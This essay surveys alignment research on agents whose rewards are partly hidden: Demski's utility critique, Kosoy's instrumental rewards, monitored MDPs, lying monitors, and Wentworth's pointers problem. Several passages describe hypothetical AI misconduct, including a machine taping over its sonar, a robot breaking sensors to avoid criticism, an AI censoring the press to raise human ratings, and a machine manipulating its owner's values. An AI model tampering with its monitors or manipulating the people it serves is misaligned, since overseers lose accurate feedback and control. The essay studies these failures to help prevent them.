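A calculation has no value if it can't change what the agent does. Suppose the warden's 0.6 comes from a computer simulation that is still running. Once the warden is sure that the final figure will be between 0.58 and 0.65, which is above the break-even point of 4/7, he or she has no reason to let it finish. A sonar survey that couldn't change the decision would have no value either. The difference is that a survey would give the warden new evidence, while the simulation only works out what the existing evidence implies.

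However, estimating the value of a calculation also takes calculation. In the digit example the estimate takes a moment, but for a chess player it could take longer than analysing the move. An agent that always worked out the ideal amount of thinking would first have to work out how long to spend on that, and so on without end, so at some point it has to rely on a habit or a rule of thumb.

### Utility without complete worlds

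All these shortcuts keep the utility function but avoid calculating most of it. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) questions whether an agent needs such a function at all. The essay criticizes "reductive utility", the view that a world is a complete physical description of the universe, that a utility function gives each world a number, and that a program could calculate that number from the description to any desired accuracy.

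The last requirement, that the agent can calculate the function, rules out some simple goals. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write each history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that reads the string can stop and return 10 when it finds a 1. But it can never return −10, because even after a million zeros the next digit could be a 1. If the agent never presses the button, the program never finishes.

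Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events, which are any propositions it can think about, such as "the fish are healthy" or "I press the button tomorrow". The values have to fit together. If we split an event E according to whether A is also true, then

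V(E) = [V(E and A) × P(E and A) + V(E and not A) × P(E and not A)] ÷ P(E)

For example, let E be "the warden leaves the fish alone" and A be "the fish are healthy". The part of E where A is true has value 10 and makes up 60% of E. The part where A is false has value 0 and makes up the other 40%, so E has value 6. The warden could split each part again, by the age of the fish or the thickness of the ice, but doesn't have to continue until the position of every atom is specified, since an event can be about fish just as well as atoms.

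Demski shows how an agent could handle the button this way. Suppose it initially assigns probability 1/4 to pressing the button on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. After n days without a press, the probability it assigns to ever pressing the button is 1 ÷ (1 + 2^n).

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
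| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Each of these figures is easy to calculate, even though no program can calculate the utility function for every complete history. An agent that could choose would press the button at once, because that is worth 10.

A defender of computable utility could avoid writing histories as endless strings by using only two outcomes, "pressed at some point" and "never pressed". The utility function is then trivial to compute, but the agent sees only one day at a time and still has to estimate the probability of each outcome. The difficulty is now in the probabilities rather than the utilities, which is where Demski also places it.

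According to a review posted with the essay, the probabilities may be uncomputable too. Suppose a machine picks a computer program at random and runs it, one step per day, pressing the button if the program halts. We can calculate the probability that the machine presses the button within any given number of days. But no program can compute the probability that it ever does so, which is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant.

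Demski's preferred version uses logical induction, which does not need exact probabilities. The agent may revise its expectations of utility in any way that traders can't easily exploit. The review criticizes the essay for not specifying the language that events are written in and not proving that such an agent would behave well. This is fair, since the essay offers only a sketch.

The review also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Yet it is common to want a program to be correct on every input, and if inputs can be any size, no general method can decide whether a program is. In practice input size is usually limited, so the answer is computable in principle, though this may not help much. A program that takes a 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and testing a billion a second would take 585 years. For a real agent, a utility function that takes centuries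 to evaluate is little better than one it can't evaluate at all.

Demski later said the essay had set up a false dichotomy by combining separate claims. Someone can assign beliefs and values to events and still think utility should be computable. An ordinary utility function also satisfies the Jeffrey–Bolker rule, because averaging it over the worlds in each event gives consistent values. The argument therefore shows that agents can do without a utility function over complete worlds, but not that having one is a mistake.

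### The procrastination paradox

The button becomes a more serious problem if pressing it later is worth more. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which pressing it for the first time on day t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing it is worth 0. The first press is worth 0.5 on day 2, 0.9 on day 10 and 0.99 on day 100. There is no best plan, because whatever day the agent chooses, the next day would be better.

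An agent that decides each day whether to press a button can end up never pressing it. Each morning it expects to press the button tomorrow, which is worth slightly more than pressing it today, so it waits. If it does this forever, it gets nothing, which is known as the procrastination paradox. Demski argues that an agent using logical induction could fall into this paradox, because logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether the agent will ever stop waiting. The belief "I will press it eventually" is consistent with any finite number of days of waiting, so the agent could be wrong even if it remains coherent and thinks as carefully as it can.

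Demski suggests that people might need to give such a system feedback to stop it from waiting forever, and leaves open how they would do so. In this example, the agent could avoid waiting forever by accepting a good plan instead of looking for the best one. If it commits to pressing the button on day 100, it comes within 0.01 of the most any plan could achieve.

Wyeth and Hutter avoid the problem by requiring utility functions to be continuous, which means that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they are identical for long enough. The button breaks this rule because a long run of zeros could begin a history worth almost 1 or one worth 0. They work with AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI normally maximises a reward it receives from outside. Wyeth and Hutter replace this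 reward with any continuous utility function of the agent's history of actions and observations, and prove that a best plan then always exists. A best plan can also exist without continuity. The original button, worth 10 on any day, breaks the rule too, but pressing it immediately is still a best plan.

Even with unlimited computing power, the agent has to decide what to do about hypotheses that don't describe a complete future. Some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses stop making predictions at some point, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. Researchers often treat the probability these programs leave unassigned as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance about what happens next, and they study a cautious rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation.

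Whether the end of the interaction means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action pays 1 at every step, while a risky action pays 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the payment. Each step's reward counts for half as much as the one before, starting at one half. If the end means death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better choice.

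Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis "exploratory and not very deep", and say that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. But the cautious rule does have one computational advantage. For suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the value of the best plan with estimates that rise towards it, though the program can't generally determine how close an estimate is.

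## When a hidden reward can be learned

Even an agent with unlimited computing power may be unable to learn how to reach its goal, because the evidence it needs may not exist. In a minimal example from Kosoy, the world has two hidden states, one worth 1 at each step and the other worth 0, and the agent has two actions, A and B. Under one hypothesis, A leads to the good state and B to the bad one, and under the other, the effects are swapped. The agent receives the same observation whatever it does, so no experiment can tell it which hypothesis is true. No agent can therefore learn to do well under both, even though it knows which state it wants and can't do any permanent damage.

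The agent may still have a best action. If it starts out 60% sure that A leads to the good state, it should choose A every time, even though it will never become more than 60% sure. In the same way, the customer with the plaque should choose the company with the better record.

### Why regret needs the hidden reward

If the agent instead starts out 50% sure, every plan earns 0.5 per step on average. The perceived reward, the agent's best estimate of the hidden reward, is also 0.5 at every step, so both rewards give every plan the same expected value, as they always do.

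The hidden reward and the perceived reward give different regret. If regret is measured with the hidden reward, the reference agent, which knows the true environment, takes the right action and earns 1 per step, so the ordinary agent's regret is 0.5 per step and never shrinks. If regret is measured with the perceived reward, the reference agent also earns only 0.5 per step, because that reward is still calculated from a 50:50 belief, and the regret is zero. Kosoy describes this second reference agent as one that knows how its observations will behave but pretends not to know the true environment when it calculates the reward. An agent that had learned nothing about its goal would have zero regret by this measure, so testing whether an agent can learn its goal requires measuring regret with the hidden reward.

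Kosoy attributes the problem to rewards that depend on labels in a model even though there is no observable difference between those labels. This would be like Alice, who donates to save people in Africa, caring instead about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition didn't affect how the world behaves.

### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy's remedy is to define rewards in terms of observable consequences. An instrumental state gives the probability of each sequence of observations for every way the agent might act from now on. Two hidden states that would always give the same probabilities count as one instrumental state. An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state. It must be continuous, so that states that would behave almost identically have almost the same reward. It must also be affine, so that a 50:50 mixture of two states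 has the average of their rewards. The agent cannot distinguish such a mixture from a coin toss between the two states, so any other value would again depend on something unobservable.

Kosoy proves that these are exactly the rewards that some experiment can estimate without bias. The experiment must be certain to end in any environment, and a fixed rule must turn its observations into a bounded score. "Without bias" means that the average score equals the reward of the state at the start of the experiment.

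An agent can estimate what leaving the fish alone is worth (10 if they are healthy, 0 if not) from the lake's sonar, even though the sonar is wrong 20% of the time. Suppose a "healthy" report scores 13⅓ and a "depleted" report scores −3⅓. If the fish are healthy, the average score is 0.8 × 13⅓ − 0.2 × 3⅓ = 10. If they are depleted, it is 0.2 × 13⅓ − 0.8 × 3⅓ = 0. The average is correct in both cases, although the score from any single survey is wrong. If the sonar were right only half the time, no scores would work, because both reports would be equally likely whether the fish were healthy or depleted.

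An experiment may ruin the thing it measures. Kosoy imagines Clippy, a machine that wants paperclips, standing outside a closed box of scrap metal. Clippy can pull levers to control mechanical arms that bend the metal, while mice run around inside and disrupt things. The sounds from the box give Clippy some idea of what is happening. It can also open a shutter and look through a window, but this makes the arms move chaotically and destroy whatever they have made. Clippy should open the shutter now and then to learn which lever movements work. But it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time to produce paperclips and keep them, so it earns most of its reward without seeing it.

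Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the agent's past observations as well as the current state. These can still be estimated by experiment, but only if the agent remembers its whole history. Attributing such a reward to an agent also reveals little about its goals, because any behaviour is optimal for some reward of this kind.

Kosoy proves a limit on regret for rewards that an experiment can estimate. The agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if the hypothesis were true, and then runs the reward experiment before drawing again. The proof assumes that the expected length of the experiment stays below a fixed limit, that there are no traps (mistakes the agent can never recover from), and that the agent can see which of a finite number of states it is in. The agent may still not know the reward of a state it can see. Kosoy's example is a robot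 that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it has to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier.

The result applies in the limit as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future. Kosoy warns that a term that disappears in this limit could be large for realistic problems.

### Goals that outlive the agent

Kosoy's model assumes an endless sequence of actions and observations, so it leaves out the agent's own death. Yet an agent may have good reason to sacrifice itself for its goal. Kosoy gives the example of a robot bodyguard that can stop an assassin's bullets only with its own body.

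One way to include death is to add a special observation that the agent receives at every step after it dies and never before. Every death is then the same instrumental state, because the same observations follow whatever happens in the world. All deaths must have the same reward, so the robot can't prefer a death that saves the person to one that doesn't. Another option is to treat the dead agent as a ghost that keeps watching the world but can no longer affect it. This would let deaths differ in value, but Kosoy considers it too fragile to rely on.

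Death is also a trap, so the limit on regret doesn't apply. An agent could give up any guarantee of learning and maximise expected utility under its initial beliefs. Its rewards would then not have to be observable, and it could value what happens after its death. Kosoy's other suggestion is to give the agent an adviser who knows which irreversible actions are safe or worthwhile. The agent would trust the adviser about those actions and learn the rest for itself. Kosoy thinks this could restore a limit on regret but leaves the proof to later work. Kosoy also speculates that people who die for others may be relying on their society in a similar way.

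### Paying to see a reward

Other researchers have studied active reinforcement learning, in which an agent must take a penalty to see its reward. Kosoy cites a 2016 version by David Krueger and co-authors, in which each query has a fixed penalty and is answered immediately. They ran experiments but did not derive a bound on regret. Kosoy's framework includes theirs as a special case, and also covers queries that take many steps and disturb the world, such as opening the shutter.

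Partial monitoring deals with feedback that may not reveal the reward at all. Researchers have studied it mainly in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses from the same options and its choices don't change the situation. The agent might see the payoffs of some options but not others, or only the range a payoff falls in. A bandit has no states, so this form of partial monitoring can't describe an agent that has to walk to another room before anyone can see what it is doing.

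*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends these ideas to sequences of actions in a changing environment. A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, consists of a monitor and an environment with states, actions and rewards. The agent can see the environment's state, but it sees the reward only through the monitor, which at each step shows either a number or ⊥, meaning "no reward seen". The monitor has its own states and actions, such as whether a camera is on and whether the agent asks for feedback, and its own rewards, which are often penalties for observing. The agent aims to maximise the total of both kinds of reward, including the environment rewards it doesn't see.

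The monitor changes what the agent sees but does not affect the environment's reward. Parisi and colleagues use the example of a household robot that gets feedback from its owner. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, no one scolds it, and the floor may dry before the owner returns, but the spill is still bad. The robot should not treat a lack of feedback as approval or conclude that breaking the sensors is a good way to avoid criticism.

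They tested several ways of handling ⊥ in a grid of nine squares. The goal gave a reward of 1, some squares carried a penalty of 10, and each monitored step carried a penalty of 0.2. In some versions the agent could ask for monitoring directly, and in another it had to press a button to switch monitoring on or off.

| What the agent does when it sees ⊥ | Behaviour it learns |
|---|---|
| Counts the reward as 0 | Crosses penalty squares unmonitored and seeks monitoring only for the goal |
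| Learns nothing from that step | Keeps asking for monitoring, and moves at random if monitoring is off and it has to find the button |
| Uses the average reward it has seen for that square and action | The best policy in every version |

They repeated each test 100 times with the same results. The last method works because the average depends only on the environment. Once the agent has seen the penalty for a square, it counts that penalty whether or not anyone is watching. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy in any finite Mon-MDP if the agent can get from any state to any other, can eventually see every environment reward, and has a monitor that never shows a false reward.

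### When some rewards never appear

Requiring every reward to appear eventually is a strong condition, since sensors may not cover the whole house and the owner may never be home in the evening. A Mon-MDP is solvable if some policy is best for every reward function that fits everything the agent could ever see. Otherwise it is unsolvable, as in Kosoy's example with actions A and B. In the worst cases, which Parisi and colleagues call hopeless, every policy is best for some reward function that fits. This happens, for example, when the monitor only ever shows ⊥.

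In an unsolvable case, the agent can aim for the minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if every reward it can never see is as low as possible. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice of three paths. Going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. However often the agent goes left, it never sees which of the two is there. The minimax-optimal policy is to go up.

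This policy ignores how likely the chest is. In one of the paper's experiments, the gold is worth 0.1, the chest 1 and the snake −10. With those values and a probability p of the chest, going left is worth p − 10(1 − p), which is more than 0.1 if p is above about 0.92. An agent that was 95% sure of the chest would expect 0.45 from going left, but under the minimax-optimal policy it would still go up to the gold. At the lake, a warden who judged each action by its worst result would restock, because the worst result of restocking is 4 and the worst result of leaving the fish alone is 0. Restocking would give up 0.4 of expected utility. Assuming the worst makes most sense when the agent has no good basis for a probability, or when the worst possible loss is much larger than any possible gain.

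### Why optimism fails

Many learning algorithms explore by being optimistic. The agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried enough is very good, so it tries it. If the reward is lower than it assumed, it lowers its estimate and looks elsewhere. This works well if the agent sees its rewards, but if it sees only ⊥, nothing lowers the estimate, and an optimistic agent facing the three paths would keep going left.

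Optimism can also fail when every reward is observable. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts near the left end and can see what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are worth the maximum, so it takes the closer one and avoids the penalty by not pushing the button. Because it sees no reward, its estimates stay the same, and it makes the same choice every time.

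If the agent cares enough about later rewards, the best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button. But the agent can only learn this by pushing the button at least once, which is a waste under any fixed assumption about what the coins are worth. *Beyond Optimism* points out that drawing hypotheses at random has the same weakness, since the agent then acts as if it already knew the rewards. Kosoy's agent also draws hypotheses at random, but it avoids the problem by regularly running the reward experiment, whether or not doing so is best under its current hypothesis.

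*Beyond Optimism* also separates exploring from collecting rewards. Its algorithm, Directed-E², regularly seeks out the combination of state and action it has tried least often, regardless of the reward it expects. As it gains experience, it spends less time on this and more on collecting rewards. It eventually finds the best policy if every reward is observable, but it explores evenly, including where it has nothing left to learn.

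### Optimism, pessimism and forced observation

The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues, called Monitored MBIE-EB, has three parts:

1. **Optimism about what it has seen.** The agent estimates the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and the effects of its actions. It adds a bonus for uncertainty about each, which shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. For an environment reward, only the visits on which the monitor showed the reward count.
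2. **Pessimism about what it has never seen.** If the monitor has never shown the reward for some state and action, the agent assumes that it is the lowest possible. This stops it from chasing a reward that will never appear, but on its own it would also stop the agent from looking for rewards that are merely hard to see.
3. **Forced observation.** In some episodes the agent ignores what it could earn and tries to make the monitor show rewards it hasn't seen yet. The bonus for trying is the highest plausible chance of success after n failed attempts, which works out as 1 − e^(−β/n), where β sets how cautious the agent is about giving up. If β is 3, the bonus is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred.

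In the three-path example, this agent would go left many times during its observation episodes, see nothing, and gradually stop trying. In its other episodes, it would act as if the left path led to the snake and go up to the gold. If the monitor revealed the result on one visit in twenty, the agent would very probably see it before giving up, and would then go left if the path led to treasure.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within a chosen margin ε of minimax-optimal on all but a limited number of steps. The limit grows with the number of states and actions and the length of an episode. It is also proportional to 1/ε³ and to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest nonzero probability that the monitor shows a reward. They also show that the dependence on ρ is close to the best any algorithm could achieve. Theirs was the first such guarantee for Mon-MDPs,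 but the settings it requires are impractical. For example, one would put all the observation episodes at the start of training. In their experiments, they tuned the settings by hand and spread these episodes out.

They compared the algorithm with Directed-E² over 30 runs of each task. In River Swim, a standard test of exploration with all rewards visible, the agent can drift left to a reward of 0.1 or swim right against the current to a reward of 1. The new algorithm learned much faster. In a grid called Bottleneck, the agent has to reach a treasure chest while avoiding a snake and several squares whose reward never appears. The new algorithm found the minimax-optimal policy even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time it was on, while Directed-E² kept visiting the squares with invisible rewards. When the new algorithm started with a model of how the 5% monitor worked, it needed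 about 30% fewer steps. Across 48 benchmarks from *Beyond Optimism*, it outperformed Directed-E² on 43 and roughly matched it on the other five.

The Bottleneck result partly reflects how the test was set up. The invisible rewards there are −10, so an agent that assumes the worst is right. If those squares had held high rewards, the same agent would have missed them, and no amount of training would have revealed the mistake. Directed-E² also starts with random guesses about rewards, and its guesses about invisible rewards never change. Kazemipour and colleagues note that Directed-E² would eventually learn to avoid these squares too if its initial guesses were pessimistic. The advantage in River Swim doesn't depend on assumptions about invisible rewards, because there are none there.

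### Guessing the rewards that never appear

The methods so far learn about each state and action separately, so an agent penalized for spilling water in the kitchen learns nothing about spilling it in the hall. Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead used neural networks to estimate rewards, which lets an agent apply what it has learned in one place to similar places. Their simulated robot waters eight plants in a room of 100 squares. It gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. Even this small world has more than 10^18 possible states, too many to list in a table.

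In one experiment, a robot saw its rewards only in the left half of a room, but it learned to water plants about equally well in both halves. Formally, this problem is unsolvable, because the robot saw nothing to rule out the possibility that plants on the right should stay dry. It succeeded because its network assumes that similar-looking plants should be treated alike, which was true in this room. People writing a will make the same assumption when they judge an executor by how they handled other people's wills.

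The next experiment added cacti to the unmonitored half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The cacti looked different to the robot, but it had never seen a penalty for watering them, and it watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation.

To reduce it, they trained 500 reward models on the same data from different random starting points. The models' predictions tended to be similar for familiar plants and different for unfamiliar ones. In the most cautious version, the robot repeatedly drew ten of the models and improved its policy using the one that gave the policy the lowest score. This time the monitored half contained both plants and cacti, and the unmonitored half also had five new kinds of plant. With a single reward model, the robot watered one new kind about four times per episode, nearly as often as the ordinary plants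 around it, though the 95% interval ran from 0.8 to 8. The cautious robot watered that kind 81% less and the ordinary plants in the same half 16% more. The robot with a single model hardly ever watered the other four new kinds, so most of the improvement came from one kind of plant.

This kind of caution also makes an agent avoid unfamiliar things that are good, so the cautious robot would leave a new plant dry even if it needed water. The robot also had an advantage over the one in the cactus experiment, because its training examples had included plants that should not be watered. If all 500 models had been trained only on plants that needed water, they might all have predicted that a cactus needed it too.

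### When the monitor shows a false reward

The guarantees for Mon-MDPs assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or ⊥. Kazemipour and colleagues assume this to rule out cases such as a monitor that always shows 0, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling also rely on it. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be stronger than necessary, because some changes to a reward do not change the best policy.

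If random errors average out, an agent that uses the average of the rewards it has seen will still approach the true figures, but more slowly. It can also correct for errors if it knows how often they occur, and the sonar scores of 13⅓ and −3⅓ include such a correction. But if the sonar were actually right only 60% of the time, those scores would average 6⅔ for healthy fish instead of 10, and more surveys would make the agent more confident in the wrong number.

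A monitor that distorts rewards can mislead an agent even when the distortion is well-meant. For example, many reinforcement learning systems clip rewards to between −1 and 1. In an example from Parisi and colleagues, an agent can move back and forth between A and B, which loses more reward than it gains, or between B and C, which breaks even. If the monitor clips the rewards, both routes appear to break even, so the agent has no reason to prefer the second.

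Suppose the left path leads to the snake but the monitor shows a treasure chest. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues is pessimistic only about rewards it has never seen, so a single false reading ends its pessimism about that path, and further visits make it more confident. Similarly, a machine that can tape over its sonar will learn that leaving depleted fish alone is worth 10 if it treats the taped readings as true.

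Suspecting its monitor does not help an agent much. A truthful monitor with a chest on the left path and a lying monitor with a snake there produce exactly the same observations, so the agent faces the same problem as in Kosoy's example. If it allowed for every possible lie, every reward function would fit its observations, and it could not learn which one was right. To learn anything, it has to assume some limit on how the monitor can be wrong, or have another source of evidence that it has reason to trust.

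## The pointers problem: what a goal's hidden variables refer to

An agent can have plenty of trustworthy evidence and still fail to serve a goal because it can't tell what the goal refers to. This hasn't come up at the lake because the warden, the owner and the machine all used the same model, in which the fish are either healthy or depleted. Suppose the owner buys a new machine that has learned its own model from years of data. This model tracks the number of fish of each age, the oxygen in the water and the parasites in the mud, and it predicts next year's fish numbers much better than the warden could. But none of its variables matches the warden's "healthy". The owner still wants healthy fish, so the machine has to find out what "healthy" means in terms of the variables it tracks.

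Wentworth chose the name "pointers problem" because the variables in people's world models feel like pointers to real things. In 2020 he considered the problem the main conceptual obstacle to building AI that pursues people's goals. He made an exception for AI that purely imitates people, which he thought would have other problems.

### Wentworth's argument

The argument is about an idealised person, so the difficulty can't come from human irrationality. It has four steps:

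1. The person revises their beliefs by the rules of probability and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Their world model is a network of variables with arrows running from causes to effects.
2. Most of these variables are latent for the person, and the person's utility depends mostly on latent ones, such as whether other people are happy.
3. The person cares about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and a false report wouldn't fulfil that hope.
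4. The variables belong to the person's model, and the world may contain nothing that matches them. People have a concept of a perpetual motion machine, for example, although such a machine is probably impossible.

This leaves it unclear what the utility function takes as its input. The input seems to be the actual state of things like trees and other people, rather than the person's estimates of it, because the person wants others to be happy and not just to look happy. But these things are variables in a model that may be wrong. The input can't be a complete physical description of the world either, because people had values long before they knew about quantum fields.

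Wentworth asks which functions of which variables, in the world or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model. He also asks for a definition of "correspond" precise enough to give a machine an objective.

Whether the machine should count a lake as healthy can depend on what "corresponds" means. Suppose the lake is full of old fish that can no longer breed. The warden's sonar detects fish but not their age, so the warden would call the lake healthy. A warden who knew how old the fish were would not. The machine should count this lake as healthy if "corresponds" means "fits the warden's past judgements", but not if it means "fits what the warden would say with all the facts". The machine can't learn which meaning to use from more data about the fish.

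Wentworth thinks some cases are clearer. The concept of a tree corresponds to a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth, and an observer who studies one tree learns something about the others. Even an alien with a very different model could notice this pattern and use it to make predictions.

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) compare a person's values to a fictional character. People can learn about Harry Potter and have beliefs about him, although they can see him only on a page or a screen. Wentworth and Lorell think people learn about their own values in a similar way, through the reward signals in their brains. On this view, someone who values trees values something real, but the value they place on trees is not another object in the world.

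### How helpers go wrong

Wentworth tests some simple ways for an AI to learn what a person wants. In one, the AI shows the person pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The person will probably not notice unless the pictures happen to include mass graves, most likely in news reports. They rank a world low when they notice the genocide, so the AI may learn to prefer worlds where genocides stay out of the news.

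For example, suppose 10% of possible worlds contain a mass killing, and the person rates a world 0 if they see evidence of one and 10 if they don't. One plan prevents half the killings and leaves the press free, while another prevents none and censors the press.

| Plan | Worlds with a killing | Killings that show up in the pictures | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent half the killings | 5% | 50% | 9.75 | 9.5 |
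| Censor the press | 10% | 5% | 9.95 | 9 |

An AI that maximises the ratings will censor the press. A person who knew which plan led to the pictures would discount reassuring pictures from a censored world, just as a machine that values the fish discounts a sonar display it has taped over.

As a remedy, the AI could describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. This would work if the person were an ideal reasoner with an accurate model and unlimited computing power. But a real person can't trace all the consequences of an action, and may predict them wrongly even with enough time. Some actions may not fit into the person's model at all. Wentworth points out that genetic engineering, for example, might have made no sense to people in premodern times.

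It is also hard to check whether the person's model is accurate enough. People usually test a model by how well it predicts their observations, but here it has to be right about variables they don't observe. Compare two wardens who look after many lakes and survey each once. Anna believes that 60% of the lakes are healthy and that the sonar is right 80% of the time. Ben believes that 80% are healthy and that the sonar is right 60% of the time. Both expect 56% of the surveys to read "healthy", so their models predict the readings equally well, however many lakes they survey. But after a "depleted" reading, Anna restocks the lake because she gives it a 0.27 probability of being healthy, while Ben leaves it alone because he gives it 0.73.

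An AI might instead try to infer what people value from their behaviour, but behaviour reveals little about how much they care about things they can't affect.

The last failure concerns the choice of model. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had argued that human values are a latent variable in the AI's model, so an AI with a faulty model may learn the wrong values. Wentworth thinks the problem is worse, because the inputs to a person's values are latent variables in the person's own model, which the designers of an AI can't choose. If a machine planned with the warden's model, it would never consider oxygen or parasites, so it would predict badly. It would predict well with its own model, but that model might have no variable for what the warden cares about.

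A machine could try to combine the two by predicting with its own model and translating the results into the warden's terms. But to translate them, it must first identify which of its variables correspond to "healthy", which is the pointers problem again.

### Demski's list of variants

People who discussed the essay often had different problems in mind. In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) separates five of them.

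| Problem | What makes it hard | Example at the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't evaluate a whole outcome, so they may choose an option that only looks good | The owner approves a plan from a summary that leaves out the parasites |
| Compressed pointer | Nobody can write out all of a person's values, so designers need something short that leads a machine to learn them | "Do what the owner wants" has to stand for thousands of preferences |
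| Identifiability | Different values can fit the same evidence | The owner's past choices fit a love of fish and a love of fishing |
| Ontology mismatch | The machine's model may lack the things a person values | The machine has variables for oxygen and parasites but none for "healthy" |
| Wireheading and manipulation | A machine may find it easier to change people's values than to satisfy them | The machine persuades the owner to be content with an empty lake |

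Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it, underlies all five problems. Demski treats it as the reason they matter. He argues that an approximation of human values has to be very close before it is a good idea to optimise it, so even a slightly wrong pointer could do a lot of harm.

According to Demski, Wentworth was mainly describing the ontology mismatch, with part of the amplified values problem mixed in. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. This reading fits the essay. The AI that shows people pictures goes wrong because they can't inspect a whole world, and it could go wrong this way even if it shared all their concepts. The machine that must choose between two models has an ontology mismatch.

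Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce one another. An AI that tracked each of these and the links between them might treat people more effectively, yet have no variable for depression itself. It would be a mistake for the AI to aim at convincing people that their depression had gone. But if it used the cruder human model, it would lose the benefit of its better understanding.

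Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. Even with a perfect translation of "healthy" into its own variables, the machine could still gain by changing what the owner wants. Demski calls the delusion box the easy wireheading problem, because an agent can avoid it by judging plans with its current utility function. In the hard version, the agent tries to satisfy human values that it is still learning, and it can make those values easier to satisfy by manipulating people.

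### Would a machine that understands English solve it?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised the main objection in the discussion of Wentworth's essay. He argued that a very capable AI will probably understand what people mean by their words, and even what they would want those words to mean if they were wiser and had clearer concepts. A person can then find the variable in the AI's model that corresponds to a concept by describing the concept in English. People would still have to make the AI care about that variable, which Ngo calls the motivation problem.

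Ngo imagines a human and an alien having a long conversation about human happiness. By the end, they agree on what happiness is and which things in the world the word refers to, but the alien still doesn't care whether humans are happy. Ngo thinks this difficulty is very different from that of a child who believes in ghosts, and that the two shouldn't share a name.

Wentworth replied with the example of an AI that has learned to maximise how often someone presses a button. The person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may understand exactly what the person wants and still provide a design with harmful side effects that they won't notice until after they press the button. Even if the right variable exists somewhere inside the AI, people need to know which variable it is or have some other way to direct the AI's training at it.

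Ngo answered that this makes a pointer depend on how a particular AI can be influenced. For an alien that obeys every command it understands, an English sentence would be enough. Other aliens might need rewards for good behaviour, brain surgery, or thousands of years of selective breeding. "Pointer" would then mean something close to a complete method for making AI do what people want. Wentworth replied that all these cases involve the same task of picking out the thing people want and nothing else.

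Adam Shimi, another researcher, questioned whether the AI would understand the words. Its concept of a fusion generator might cover only what makes fusion efficient, while the person's includes safety features. Physicists of different eras have likewise used words such as "gravity" to mean rather different things.

Ngo and Wentworth disagree partly about what to call the problem. Ngo's answer is about which variables correspond, while Wentworth's reply is about how to turn that correspondence into an objective for an AI, which the original essay had also asked. They agree that an AI could understand a goal perfectly and not pursue it.

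### What language models have settled

Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that accurate prediction requires a model to learn rich cognitive patterns. Most of the text comes from people, so a model that predicts it well has to represent human concepts in some form. A current model asked whether the fish in a frozen lake are healthy will answer about fish, not about sonar displays. For everyday concepts, this largely settles the question of understanding in Ngo's favour.

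Shimi's doubt still applies to concepts that people have never written about. Bostock (2026), in *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, argues that an AI much more intelligent than humans would need such concepts. Using nonsense words, he asks what a virtuous version of today's Claude would think about "plorking" humanity's "greenge" as opposed to "warthing" it. Human text contains no answer, so the AI would have to extend its values to the new case by itself.

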